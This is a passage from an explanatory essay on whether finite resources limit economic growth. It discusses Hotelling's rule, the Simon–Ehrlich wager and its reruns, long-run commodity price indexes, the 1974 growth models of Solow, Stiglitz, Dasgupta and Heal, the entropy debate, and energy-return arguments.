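The late 2020s should be more informative, because the scenarios diverge after 2020. If depletion is limiting growth as in the adjusted model, industrial output per person should fall for several years without a war, pandemic or financial crisis to explain it, and food per person should fall afterwards. Mines and wells should also take a fast-growing share of the world's investment. If food production falls while minerals stay cheap to extract, that would suggest the pollution scenario instead. A gentle levelling-off would be harder to interpret, because it fits both the technology scenario and an ordinary slowdown. A rising death rate would also be hard to interpret, because an ageing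 population has more deaths each year even if everyone lives longer.

So far there is no clear turning point. World manufacturing output was still growing in 2025. Nebel and colleagues took a fall in the United Nations' Human Development Index after 2019 as a possible sign of a turning point, but the fall coincided with the pandemic and the index later recovered. *联合国报告：全球人类发展进程放缓至历史最低点* (尚, 2026), published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in December 2026, reported that human development was advancing at its slowest pace on record outside the pandemic. World3 would show such a slowdown before a decline, but the slowdown has many other possible explanations, including weak growth in poor countries.

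### Failed optimism and useful warnings

In his 1956 paper, Hubbert also made the optimistic forecast that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels and last for centuries. Two years earlier Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s American officials expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but only about 100 were running that year. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they assumed, and reactors had become more expensive as safety rules tightened and construction took longer. Two new reactors in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. Although engineers knew how to split uranium atoms, they had not found out how to build the plants cheaply.

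Optimism about a living resource can do more damage. In the 1980s Canadian government scientists overestimated the number of cod off Newfoundland, and officials set catch limits that were far too high. The stock collapsed, and in 1992 the government closed the fishery, putting tens of thousands of people out of work.

Counting famous mistakes cannot show how often warnings of scarcity are wrong, because people recall vivid failures much more easily than accurate forecasts. Few have heard that the United Nations projected in 1958 that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000, which was within 3% of the actual figure. Shendruk collected about 280 dated predictions of the end of the world and doubts that the list is anywhere near complete. Every prediction on such a list must have failed, because nobody could have compiled it if one had come true.

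A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to phase the gases down. The layer is now slowly recovering. Comparing only the warning with the outcome would wrongly suggest that Molina and Rowland had exaggerated.

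Defenders of other failed forecasts also sometimes argue that the warning prompted people to prevent the shortage. *The Population Bomb* cannot have caused the Green Revolution, which was already raising India's grain harvests when the book appeared. Older fears of famine did contribute, by helping to persuade foundations and governments to pay for crop research. Fear of running out also contributed to the shale boom, since the US government began funding research on shale gas after the shortages of the 1970s. *The Coal Question* helped persuade William Gladstone, then in charge of Britain's finances, to propose paying off more of the national debt while the coal lasted.

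## What commodity prices show

Because nobody knows how much of a mineral people will eventually be able to extract, Simon and many other economists judge scarcity by price. If buyers want more copper than miners can easily supply, the price rises, whatever geologists think is in the ground. The price can also respond to expected shortages. An owner who expects copper to be much more valuable in ten years has a reason to leave it unmined, which reduces supply and raises the price today.

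### Hotelling's rule

The American economist Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 how fast the price of a finite mineral should rise. Suppose a tonne of metal sells for $100 and costs $60 to extract, so the owner of a tonne in the ground can make $40 by selling it now. At an interest rate of 5%, that $40 will grow to $42 in a year. If owners expect to make more than $42 by waiting, they hold their metal back, and today's price rises. If they expect to make less, they sell now, and today's price falls. The market settles only when both choices pay equally well, so the owner's gain on each tonne has to grow by 5% a year:

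p(t) − c = (p(0) − c)(1 + r)^t

Here p is the price, c is the cost of extracting one more tonne, r is the interest rate and t is the number of years. Economists call the difference between price and cost the scarcity rent. Only the rent grows at the rate of interest, so the price rises more slowly. For a given starting price, the smaller the initial rent, the more slowly the price rises. The table shows three metals that all start at $100 a tonne, with an interest rate of 5%.

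| Year | Cost stays at $60 | Cost stays at $90 | Cost starts at $90 and falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $125 | $106 | $90 |
| 20 | $166 | $117 | $87 |
| 30 | $233 | $133 | $92 |
| 40 | $342 | $160 | $111 |
| 50 | $519 | $205 | $147 |

In the last column, the price falls for about 19 years because better mining methods lower it faster than the growing rent raises it. It takes about 35 years to return to its starting level. So a price can fall for decades even when the rule holds exactly.

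Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, explains that the rule changes when extraction costs rise with depletion, as Jevons described for coal. The rent then grows more slowly than the rate of interest and may eventually shrink to nothing. People stop mining when the next tonne would cost more to extract than anyone will pay, and leave the rest in the ground.

The evidence for the rule is poor. Schmidt (1988), in *Hotelling's Rule Repealed*, found that important exhaustible resources had not become more expensive in real terms over the previous century. A 1982 study by Margaret Slade had seemed to support the rule. She examined eleven metals and fuels from 1870 to 1978 and found that many of their prices had bottomed out in the 1960s and begun to rise, much as in the last column of the table. But when other economists added thirteen more years of data,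 they found no statistical basis for saying that prices had turned upward. A 2006 study of the same eleven commodities, which Livernois treats as the state of knowledge, found price trends that lasted for a while and then ended in sudden jumps. More of the trends were downward than upward, and the commodities followed no common pattern.

One explanation is that scarcity rent is too small to notice. Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro, in an article described in Giberson's *Hotelling Takedown*, question the usual assumption that rent makes up much of the price of oil and coal. If they are right, changes in cost and demand will hide the rule's effect on prices for a long time. Hotelling may not have expected the rule to fit real mines anyway. According to CNRS's *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool*, two researchers who studied his drafts and letters concluded that he had devised it by 1924 for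 abstract assets.

The lack of a rising trend still suggests that mine owners did not expect scarcity to make their minerals much more valuable soon. Their expectations can be wrong, though owners lose money on bad forecasts.

### What it costs to extract a tonne

A commodity's price depends on rent, taxes and demand as well as on how hard it is to produce. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse tried to isolate the difficulty of production by measuring how much labour and capital American producers needed for each unit of farm produce, minerals and timber between 1870 and 1957. If resources were becoming harder to obtain, producers should have needed more labour and capital per unit.

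Barnett and Morse found that the labor and capital needed to produce a unit of output in the United States fell between 1870 and 1957 by about half in farming and by more than three-quarters in mining, but rose by about half in forestry. So a renewable resource became harder to obtain, while finite minerals became much easier to obtain. Livernois reports that Barnett and Morse also found no discernible upward trend in real mineral prices over the same period, even though people were using minerals at an increasing rate.

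These costs include labour and capital but not fuel, so part of the fall in mining costs could reflect machines running on cheap coal and oil doing work that miners once did. The costs also cover only what people have already extracted, and a miner's costs can keep falling until the good ore is gone.

Later studies tried to separate the effects of better methods and poorer deposits. In Canadian asbestos mining, better technology alone would have raised productivity by 76% between 1953 and 1982, but declining ore quality cut the gain to 13%. The cost of finding natural gas rose by about 2.7% a year, but would have risen by about 22% a year without new technology. Offshore oil and gas producers in the Gulf of Mexico more than made up for depletion between 1947 and 1998. Depletion held back all three industries, sometimes substantially, and technology fully overcame it in asbestos mining and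 Gulf oil and gas production.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In *Social Science Quarterly*, Simon offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run. Ehrlich, whose famine forecasts had already failed, accepted in 1980 with the scientists John Holdren and John Harte. They could choose any materials and any period longer than a year, and they picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten over ten years.

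Simon and Ehrlich's group priced $200 worth of each metal in September 1980, so the whole basket cost $1,000. In September 1990 they would price the same quantities again and correct for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the basket had become more expensive, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if the basket had become cheaper. *Luck or Insight*, a 2020 HumanProgress article by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, reports that the real price fell by 36%. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

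The cheque was for more than $360, which is 36% of the original $1,000, because it was in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices had risen by about 58% over the decade, so the basket of metals would have cost about $1,580 if it had kept pace with them. It actually cost about $1,004, hardly more than its original price before adjusting for inflation. The difference of $576 was 36% of $1,580.

Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) breaks the result down by metal. The real prices of tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, and the price of copper fell by about 20%. Nickel and chromium became only slightly cheaper, and a year before the bet ended, both were more expensive than in 1980.

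In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) repeated the bet with the same five metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The 1980s were one of the fifteen worst periods for him, and the best was 1998 to 2008. He would have won 59.5% of 25-year bets.

These figures are weaker evidence against Simon than they look. The 99 periods overlap heavily, since 1950–1960 and 1951–1961 share nine years, so they contain only about eleven separate decades. The average gain is also misleading when prices swing widely. If a price doubles in one decade and halves in the next, Ehrlich gains 100% and then loses 50%, for an average gain of 25%, even though the price is back where it started. The data also stop in 2008, at the end of a steep rise in metal prices.

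In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski treated the Simon-Ehrlich bet as a financial trade, with Simon as the short seller, who profits when an asset falls in price. They simulated how metal prices might have moved and repeated the bet many times. According to the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), Simon won 37% of the simulated bets and Ehrlich 63%. But they also found that Ehrlich would still have lost in the 1980s with a more varied basket, though it might have saved him a few hundred dollars, so his choice of decade hurt him more than his choice of metals.

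Pooley and Tupy reran the bet with time prices, the hours a worker needs to earn the money for the basket.

| Rerun | Price measure | Share of bets Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 99 ten-year periods | Real price | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 84 periods of 25 years | Real price | 40.5% |
| Emmett and Grabowski, simulation | Real price | 37% |
| Pooley and Tupy, 110 ten-year periods | Time price | 54.2% |
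| Pooley and Tupy, 73 periods not ending in a US war year | Time price | 69.9% |

The last row depends on a clause in the contract that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Pooley and Tupy therefore dropped every period that ended during a war, from the First World War to the War on Terror. There is a case for this, because wars push up metal prices without any depletion. But Pooley and Tupy kept the periods that began during a war, which start from high prices, so their selection favours Simon.

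Simon would have won only 54.2% of the ten-year bets, even though the time price of the five metals fell by 87.2% between 1900 and 2019, an average of about 16% a decade. Booms and slumps move metal prices so much that a decade is too short to test either man's view of the long run.

### Forty-two commodities since 1900

The economist David Jacks provides a longer and broader record, tracking the real prices of 42 commodities, including grain, meat, metals, coal and oil. *From boom to bust* (Jacks, 2024) extends the series to 2023. In an index that weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975, real prices have risen by 41% since 1900, 47% since 1950 and 16% since 1975. The increase since 1950 averages 0.53% a year. Prices were slightly lower in 1950 than in 1900, so the whole rise since 1900 came after 1950.

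The index depends heavily on the choice of weights. Suppose oil triples in price and wheat halves. If oil makes up 20% of the index and wheat 80%, the index doesn't change (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1). If each makes up half, it rises by 75%. An earlier edition of the series weighted commodities by the value of their production in 2011, when oil was expensive and so counted for more.

| Weights | Change since 1900 | Change since 1950 | Change since 1975 |
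|---|---|---|---|
| Production in 1975 (prices to 2023) | +41% | +47% | +16% |
| Production in 2011 (prices to 2013) | +245% | +178% | +39% |

Jacks emphasises that the weights and the period can change the apparent trend. Weights explain only part of the gap between the two rows, because the rows also end at different points in a price cycle that peaked in 2010 and was near its bottom by 2023.

The average combines two opposite trends. *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks 2013), the paper behind the series, shows that commodities people grow became cheaper in real terms, while those they take from the ground, especially energy, became more expensive. This fits the view that supplies of finite resources are harder to expand than supplies of renewable ones, although timber, a renewable resource, became more expensive in Barnett and Morse's study.

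Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, compared more than 100 commodities in January 2026 and found a similar but weaker split. Farm goods had become cheaper, fossil fuels slightly more expensive and minerals slightly cheaper. Potter thinks prices fall most when production resembles manufacturing, a repeated process that people can keep improving and automating. Industrial diamonds fell in price by 99.9% between 1900 and 2021 because manufacturers learned to make them and now provide about 99% of the supply. Oil and metal producers can also improve their methods, but they have to contend with depletion.

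The starting year also matters. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, reports that Jacks's index was lower in 2024 than in 1980 but higher than in 1975. Commodities were unusually expensive in 1980, which helped Simon win and makes later prices look low in any comparison that begins that year. Of the four wager metals in the series, copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, while nickel and tin cost less.

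Supply can also grow enormously with only a small rise in price. Our World in Data notes that the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as in 1900, at similar real prices. If the supply of usable ore had been nearly fixed, demand on that scale should have driven prices up many times over.

### Real prices and hours of work

Suppose a kilogram of copper costs $10 and a worker earns $20 an hour, so the copper's time price is 30 minutes of work. Forty years later, with no inflation, the copper still costs $10 but the worker earns $40 an hour. The real price is the same, but the time price has halved to 15 minutes. If inflation had also doubled every price and wage, the copper would cost $20 and the worker would earn $80 an hour, so the time price would still be 15 minutes.

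If copper had instead risen to $15, its real price would be up by 50% and its time price would still be down by a quarter. Copper would have become easier to afford even though it was scarcer compared with other goods.

The real price of copper is therefore a better guide than its time price to whether people have become better at supplying copper than at supplying other goods. The time price measures how long an ordinary person must work to buy the copper. It can fall because mining has improved or because workers in other industries have become more productive, so a fall is not by itself evidence that knowledge has made copper more plentiful. But it is good evidence that scarcity has not stopped wages from buying more copper, which matters more for economic growth. Commodities become easier to afford as long as their real prices rise more slowly than real wages.

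In HumanProgress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026), the time prices of all 50 basic commodities fell between 1980 and 2025, by an average of 70.9%. At that average, what took an hour's work to buy in 1980 took about 18 minutes in 2025. Part of the fall comes from starting in 1980, when prices were at a peak, but the five metals of the wager show a similar trend from 1900, when prices were not at such a peak.

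The index itself rose more than sixfold over those 45 years. It multiplies the amount an hour's work can buy, which rose 3.44-fold, by world population, which rose 1.85-fold. If population doubled and nothing became easier to afford, the index would still double, so it can't serve as independent evidence that population growth makes resources abundant.

Time prices do avoid a serious problem with real prices, which depend on how statisticians measure inflation. Official indexes tend to overstate inflation because they are slow to account for better products and for buyers switching to cheaper ones. If an index overstates inflation by one percentage point a year, a real price that appears flat over a century has risen about 2.7-fold. Livernois cites a 2006 study by Peter Svedberg and John Tilton in which the real price of copper fell between 1870 and 2000 with the standard inflation adjustment,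 but rose once they corrected for this bias.

The choice of wage adds a smaller uncertainty. An American blue-collar worker could buy 7.84 baskets of the five metals in 2019 with the same amount of work that bought one in 1900, while an unskilled worker could buy 4.86.

### What prices leave out

Cartels can raise prices even when plenty of material remains in the ground. The Council on Foreign Relations describes oil after the rise of OPEC, the exporters' cartel, as the glaring exception to a long decline in real resource prices. A cartel can also make prices rise more slowly over time, because Hotelling's theory predicts that a monopolist's price starts higher than a competitive one and then increases at a slower rate. In the case of tin, a cartel of governments propped up the price until their fund ran out of money in 1985, and the price roughly halved within months. That fall accounted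 for part of Simon's gain in the wager, though he would probably have won without it.

War raises prices just as a sudden shortage does. The price of chromium jumped after Russia, a major supplier, invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2026 Econbrowser, an economics blog, reported US government figures that put diesel 67.5% above its price before that year's war with Iran. Neither increase is evidence that the world had used up its chromium or oil.

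Prices may also understate future scarcity. A price reflects future scarcity only if traders know about it and owners expect to keep what they leave unsold. An oil company that fears its host government will seize its wells has a strong reason to pump quickly, which keeps today's price low and makes the later shortage worse.

Even well-informed traders give little weight to the distant future. At 5% interest, a tonne of metal that will bring its owner $10,000 in a hundred years is worth only about $76 today. A low price today therefore does not show whether the metal will be severely scarce in a century.

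Prices also omit damage that nobody pays for, and the two sides disagreed partly over this when they tried to arrange another bet. Kirchner recounts that Ehrlich declined Simon's offer of a larger bet on commodities. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a bet on other indicators, many of them environmental, and Simon rejected it. A later evaluation found that the results for Ehrlich and Schneider's indicators were mixed, while the measures of human welfare that Simon preferred had improved considerably.

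These omissions determine what kind of price record would favour each side. Ehrlich's view would gain strong support if the real prices of many unrelated minerals rose faster than wages for several decades, without a war or cartel to explain it. The labour, capital and energy needed to produce each tonne should also rise, and high prices should fail to bring in enough new supply or substitutes to reverse the trend. The boom after 2001 began this way. Real copper prices rose by 26% a year until 2007, and real nickel prices by 36%. Livernois doubted at the time that the boom would last, because Hotelling's rule could not justify such fast increases. The broader commodity cycle turned down after 2010.

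Industrial diamonds and most farm goods have become cheaper in the long run, as Simon predicted. Energy has not, and the slow rise in Jacks's index since 1950 counts against Simon's prediction as a general rule. But optimism about growth requires only that real prices rise more slowly than incomes, as they have so far.

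## Can output keep growing on finite materials and energy?

Past prices can't show whether output could keep growing while the supply of a finite resource shrank towards zero, because that has not yet happened. Economists have used models to study the possibility. In 1974, soon after *The Limits to Growth* and the first oil crisis, the *Review of Economic Studies* published papers on it by Solow, by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, and by Joseph Stiglitz. In *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, Stiglitz (1974) looked for the conditions under which an economy could sustain its consumption per person, and listed three forces that counteract a resource's shrinking supply: technical change, the use of machines in place of the resource, and returns to scale.

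### The models of 1974

People must eventually use less of a finite resource each year, or they will exhaust it. Whether output must also fall depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between the resource and capital.

Suppose an economy makes 100 units of output a year from 100 machines and 100 tonnes of a resource, and both inputs matter equally at the start. The supply of the resource then falls to 1 tonne a year.

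| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 machines and 1 tonne | Output with 10,000 machines and 1 tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and the resource is 0.5, a tonne of the resource supports at most 2 units of output, however many machines people build. A stock of a million tonnes can then yield at most 2 million units in total, so annual output has to decline towards zero. At an elasticity of 2, machines can produce a good deal without the resource. The difficult case is an elasticity of exactly 1, where a hundred times as many machines can make up for having only a hundredth of the material.

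Solow asked whether an economy with an elasticity of 1 could keep consumption constant for ever, with no technical progress and a constant population. Output is then

Y = K^α R^γ

where K is capital, R is the amount of the resource used each year, and α and γ are the shares of income that go to the owners of each. If people invest the same amount every year, capital grows in a straight line. To keep output constant, they can let resource use fall in proportion to K^(−α/γ).

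With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.05, the exponent is −6. Suppose the economy starts with 100 units of capital and adds 1 a year. After a century it has 200 units and needs only 1/64 as much of the resource each year as at the start. After two centuries it has 300 units and needs 1/729 as much. Its total resource use over all future time equals 20 years' use at the original rate, so a stock of that size would never run out.

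The sum is finite only if α is larger than γ, so Solow's condition for lasting consumption is that capital's share of income exceeds the resource's share. In modern economies, capital's share is several times as large. But the result also requires that machines never wear out. If 5% of them wore out each year, replacing them as the stock grew would eventually take more than all output, and only technical progress could prevent a decline.

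Dasgupta and Heal found that an economy may decline even when it doesn't have to. As machines multiply and the resource dwindles, each extra machine adds less to output. Suppose people give well-being a year from now 1% less weight than well-being today. Once the return on a new machine falls below 1%, they prefer to consume more now and save less, and in the long run consumption shrinks towards zero. In this model, distant generations are poor because of the choices earlier ones made. Dasgupta and Heal also allowed for an invention that would replace the resource altogether but arrive at an unknown date.

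### Growth while resource use falls

Technical progress makes growth possible as well as steady consumption. Keep the elasticity at 1, and add technology A and a population N:

Y = A K^α R^γ N^(1−α−γ)

Let technology improve at a rate g, population grow at a rate n, and resource use fall at a rate s. The growth rate of output is then the sum of the growth rates of the inputs, each multiplied by its share:

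growth of Y = g + α × (growth of K) − γs + (1 − α − γ)n

In the long run capital grows as fast as output. Substituting the growth of Y for the growth of K, solving, and subtracting n to get growth per person gives

growth per person = (g − γ(s + n))/(1 − α)

The term γs is the loss from using less of the resource each year, and γn is the loss from sharing it among more people. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the capital people build from extra output.

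Suppose technology improves by 1.3% a year, resource use falls by 1% a year and population grows by 1% a year, while the resource's share is 0.05 and capital's share is 0.3. Resource use per person then falls by about 2% a year, which subtracts 0.05 × 2%, or 0.1 percentage points, from technical progress. Output per person grows by 1.2%/0.7, or about 1.7% a year. If production did not need the resource, output per person would grow by 1.3%/0.7, or about 1.9% a year. After a century, output per person would be about 5.5 times its starting level instead of 6.3 times.

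If technical progress dropped to 0.1% a year, growth per person would stop. People can make s as small as they like by using the resource more slowly, but the term γn remains. Consumption per person can therefore be kept from falling only if technical progress is at least γ times population growth, a condition Stiglitz derived. In this example, that minimum is 0.05% a year.

That requirement is modest, but the formula assumes a great deal about what technology can do. In the example, total output grows by about 2.7% a year while resource use falls by 1%. Each tonne therefore has to support about 40 times as much output after a century as at the start, and more than 100 million times as much after five centuries.

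The formula also takes technical progress as given, since Stiglitz's model does not explain where that progress comes from (Groth and Schou 2002). In Jones's theory, g depends on how fast research effort grows, so a shortage of new ideas would do far more damage than the resource does in this example.

The models of 1974 describe a fall in resource use that has not begun for most minerals. Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth*, assembled data on 65 minerals from 1700 to 2018. They found that real prices had fluctuated around flat or declining trends, whereas standard theory predicts rising prices and falling production for a finite resource. While use of a resource is growing, as it has for copper since 1900, s is negative and the resource can add to growth.

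### What finite minerals cost

Nordhaus estimated how much scarcity would slow growth between 1980 and 2050. For each resource, he compared output under the expected supply with output if buyers could have as much as they wanted at existing prices. The difference is the output lost to scarcity.

| Scarce resource | Loss of world output in 2050 | Reduction in annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
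| Oil, gas and other fuels | 10.3% | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 |

Pollution and climate change brought the total to 0.31 percentage points. Nordhaus concluded that growth in output per person would slow by about a fifth, from 1.6% a year to 1.29%. Fuels account for half of this slowdown. The figure for minerals comes from a detailed study of copper, which he and his colleagues extended to other metals.

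Nordhaus called the estimates "extremely tentative". They depend on an energy model from the 1970s, in which cheap fuels ran down and prices rose. Oil cost less in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, contrary to what the model implied for the first half of the period. Depletion may have slowed growth more at other times. American labour productivity growth fell by 1.5 percentage points after 1973, and economists who studied the fall attributed about a quarter of a point to poorer deposits and the cost of controlling pollution.

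In *Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion*, Weitzman (1999) used current prices instead of forecasts to measure the loss from running out of minerals. Suppose a family earns $50,000 from work and $1,000 from selling silver kept in a chest in the attic. It can spend $51,000 this year, but the $1,000 will stop when the chest is empty. A country's scarcity rent from minerals is likewise income that ends when the stock runs out. Weitzman proved that, in a simple economy, this rent as a share of net output equals the average loss of consumption because minerals will run out, compared with a world in which they would flow forever at today's rate and cost.

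In 1994 a tonne of crude oil sold for $113 and cost about $57 to extract at the margin. That left a rent of $56 a tonne, or $170 billion on 3 billion tonnes. The rent on fourteen minerals totalled $341 billion, or 1.5% of the world's net output of $22.2 trillion. More than four-fifths of it came from oil and gas, and only $9 billion from copper. Future technical progress makes the loss from depletion smaller relative to what people will have. Allowing for this, Weitzman put the loss at 1.1% of consumption and thought it could hardly exceed 2%. By the same method, technical progress was worth about 40 times as much.

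The two results are not directly comparable. Nordhaus gives the loss in a single year, after costs have built up for seven decades. Weitzman averages over all future years, gives the near future the most weight, and uses prices from a year when oil was cheap. His method has the advantage of requiring no assumption about the elasticity of substitution, because rents should already reflect any severe scarcity that owners expect. But it shares the weaknesses of prices as a guide to scarcity, and it counts a cartel's profits as rent. Weitzman also left out pollution, and thought that any serious limits to growth probably lay outside the minerals market.

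### Shortage and the direction of invention

An elasticity of 1 looks much too high for energy over short periods. When the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, Americans could not quickly replace their cars, boilers and furnaces, so they went on buying nearly as much fuel and spent a larger share of their income on it. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) fits a production function to American data since the mid-twentieth century and finds that the elasticity between fossil energy and the combination of capital and labour was close to zero from one year to the next.

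Over the long run, invention makes energy far easier to replace than it is in any single year. If energy were as hard to replace over decades, falling energy use would be disastrous, as in the top row of the table of elasticities. Hassler and colleagues also used the data to work out how fast two kinds of technology had improved. Energy-saving technology, which gets more output from each unit of fuel, improved slowly before 1973 and much faster afterwards. Improvement in technology that saves capital and labour slowed at about the same time. They concluded that expensive energy had led firms to redirect their research.

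Growing output while using less energy takes a lot of invention. If energy use falls by 1% a year and other inputs can't replace energy within a year (an elasticity of zero), energy-saving technology has to improve by about 2.5% a year for output to grow by 1.5%. Researchers working on saving energy can't also work on saving labour, so scarcity slows growth even when they succeed.

The evidence for redirected research is mainly that the two changes happened together soon after the oil shocks, and both have other possible causes. The United States also began to import more goods that take a lot of energy to make, which lowers its energy use per dollar of output without any invention. But the finding still weakens the case for treating the elasticity as fixed. The elasticity depends partly on what people have learned to do, and they learn more about saving a resource when it becomes expensive.

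### The argument from entropy

Some critics argue that physics limits which resources people can learn to do without. When coal burns, none of its energy disappears, but it ends up as lukewarm heat that can no longer drive an engine. Entropy measures this loss of usefulness, and it never falls in a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings.

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) that economies depend on using up concentrated ores and fuels, so using them for luxuries leaves less for future generations. In a passage that Nordhaus quotes, Georgescu-Roegen wrote that the best use of iron was to make ploughs and harrows, "not Rolls Royces, not even agricultural tractors". He later called Solow and Stiglitz's treatment of resources a "conjuring trick" because, in their equations, an ever-smaller amount of material could support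 the same output.

Daly, his former student, renewed the attack in 1997 in the journal *Ecological Economics*. Costanza (1997) explains in *Answering Georgescu-Roegen* that the journal invited Solow and Stiglitz to respond because Daly's paper was almost a direct challenge to them. Daly argued that adding machines and workers can't replace materials, because their job is to transform those materials into products. He compared the 1974 models to baking a cake with only a cook and a kitchen, and then claiming that a bigger kitchen could make a bigger cake from less flour.

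Solow (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow-Stiglitz*, replied that the most important substitution was of renewable resources for exhaustible ones, such as sunlight for oil. He accepted that the entropy law applied to everything but thought it had no practical importance over the short periods economists study. He had written in 1974 that catastrophe was unavoidable if output per unit of resource had an effective upper limit.

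Stiglitz (1997), in *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, agreed that Daly was right to worry about waste and environmental damage, but thought Daly had misunderstood what such models were for. Stiglitz said they were meant to answer questions about the next 50 or 60 years, and that nobody took their results for the infinite future seriously. This is a fair defence of the models, but it means they cannot be used to prove that growth can last for ever.

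Nordhaus put the drag from entropy at zero. Nearly all the useful energy people use up is in fuels, so his estimate for fuels already includes the loss. The Earth is also not a closed system, since it receives energy from the sun. Georgescu-Roegen himself wrote that the whole stock of natural resources was worth no more than "a few days of sunlight". Nordhaus also calculated that a flight from Washington to New Haven burned more than 80,000 times as much energy per passenger as the unavoidable work of the trip, so most present use is far above any physical minimum.

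Georgescu-Roegen also argued that some of every metal inevitably scatters beyond recovery, as when coins wear thin, so even unlimited energy could not keep an economy supplied with materials. Physicists do not recognise this as a law, because enough energy can in principle gather scattered atoms. His claim still describes a practical problem well, because collecting those atoms can cost far more than the metal is worth.

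The physical argument is strongest when applied to one product at a time. The chemistry of aluminium smelting requires at least about 6,000 kilowatt-hours a tonne, and smelters now use 14,000. Better methods can therefore cut energy use by a little more than half, but no amount of capital can cut it further. The elasticity of substitution between energy and machines can't stay at 1 indefinitely for aluminium, or for any other product with a fixed physical description.

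But an economy can change what it produces. The minimum for aluminium does not determine how much value people can get from a tonne of it, or whether they will want something else. *Natural resources in the theory of production*, a study of the controversy, concludes that neither side definitively proved its case. Solow and Stiglitz assumed unlimited resource productivity because the assumption was useful in a model, and Georgescu-Roegen and Daly did not show how limits on physical processes lead to a limit on the value of output.

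### Energy that people can manufacture

Solow's reply depends on whether an economy can run as well on sunlight as it has on coal and oil. Lemoine compares energy sources by what people must do to get more of each, and asks what happens to output per person if technology in general stops improving.

| Energy source | How people get more | Output per person without technical progress |
|---|---|---|
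| Harvested, such as wood | Put more labour and tools on the same land | Falls as population grows |
| Mined, such as coal | Open more mines and send in more workers and machines | Holds steady |
| Tapped, such as oil and gas | Drill more wells | Holds steady, or falls if energy runs short |
| Manufactured, such as solar panels | Build more panels | Holds steady, falls or grows |

Land limits the supply of wood, as it does food in Malthus's valley, so a larger population has less wood per person. Coal removes this limit because a larger population can open more mines. Output per person then holds steady without any invention, so even slow technical progress makes people richer.

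The result for coal assumes that people find new deposits at least as fast as the population grows, or that good sites are so plentiful that the rate of discovery doesn't matter. Lemoine thinks this is reasonable because coal remains abundant after centuries of mining. The model therefore describes growth before exhaustion becomes a concern, unlike the 1974 models, which cover growth as the stock runs down.

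Unlike in a mine, extra workers can't do much to raise an oil well's output, because natural pressure sets the flow once the well is drilled. Drilling also takes energy. If other inputs can't replace that energy and each well yields too little, an economy may have to put so much energy into new wells that it can't maintain the supply for everything else.

Analysts describe this danger with the energy return on energy invested. If producers get 20 units of energy for each unit they use, 5% of output goes back into producing energy. At a return of 5 the share is 20%, and at 2 it is half. Analysts call this steep rise at low returns the "net energy cliff". Published estimates of the lowest return that could sustain a modern society range from 1.1 to 15. The return on fossil fuels has been falling, and some analysts put the return on an all-renewable system at only about 5, though others expect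 it to be higher and to rise. Lemoine considers the ratio an unreliable warning sign. In his simulations, an economy can decline while its return is still above the critical level, and can grow while its return falls towards that level.

Solar panels can escape these limits because the energy they produce is one of the inputs needed to make more panels. Suppose a panel takes one year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, which is roughly true in sunny places, and 4% of panels wear out each year. If manufacturers use 8% of all solar energy to build panels, the new panels add 8% to the energy supply each year and the worn-out ones subtract 4%. The supply then grows by 4% a year for as long as manufacturers keep reinvesting 8%.

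This requires energy to be the only input that limits production. At present, factories also need workers, whose number grows only with the population. Lemoine therefore finds that manufactured energy can drive growth by itself in two cases. Either energy can largely replace other inputs in making panels, or robots build both the panels and more robots. In both cases, the process must also yield enough energy to more than offset wear and population growth.

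Even then, output grows slowly. In Lemoine's model, output per person grows at a fraction of the growth rate of energy per person. The fraction is energy's share of income divided by the combined shares of energy and labour. If those shares are 5% and 65%, energy growing by 4% a year per person raises output per person by less than 0.3% a year. Lemoine's simulation gives 0.2% to 0.3%. Most of what people buy depends far more on labour than on energy, so abundant energy alone does not make everything else abundant. Robots that could also do the rest of the economy's work would change this.

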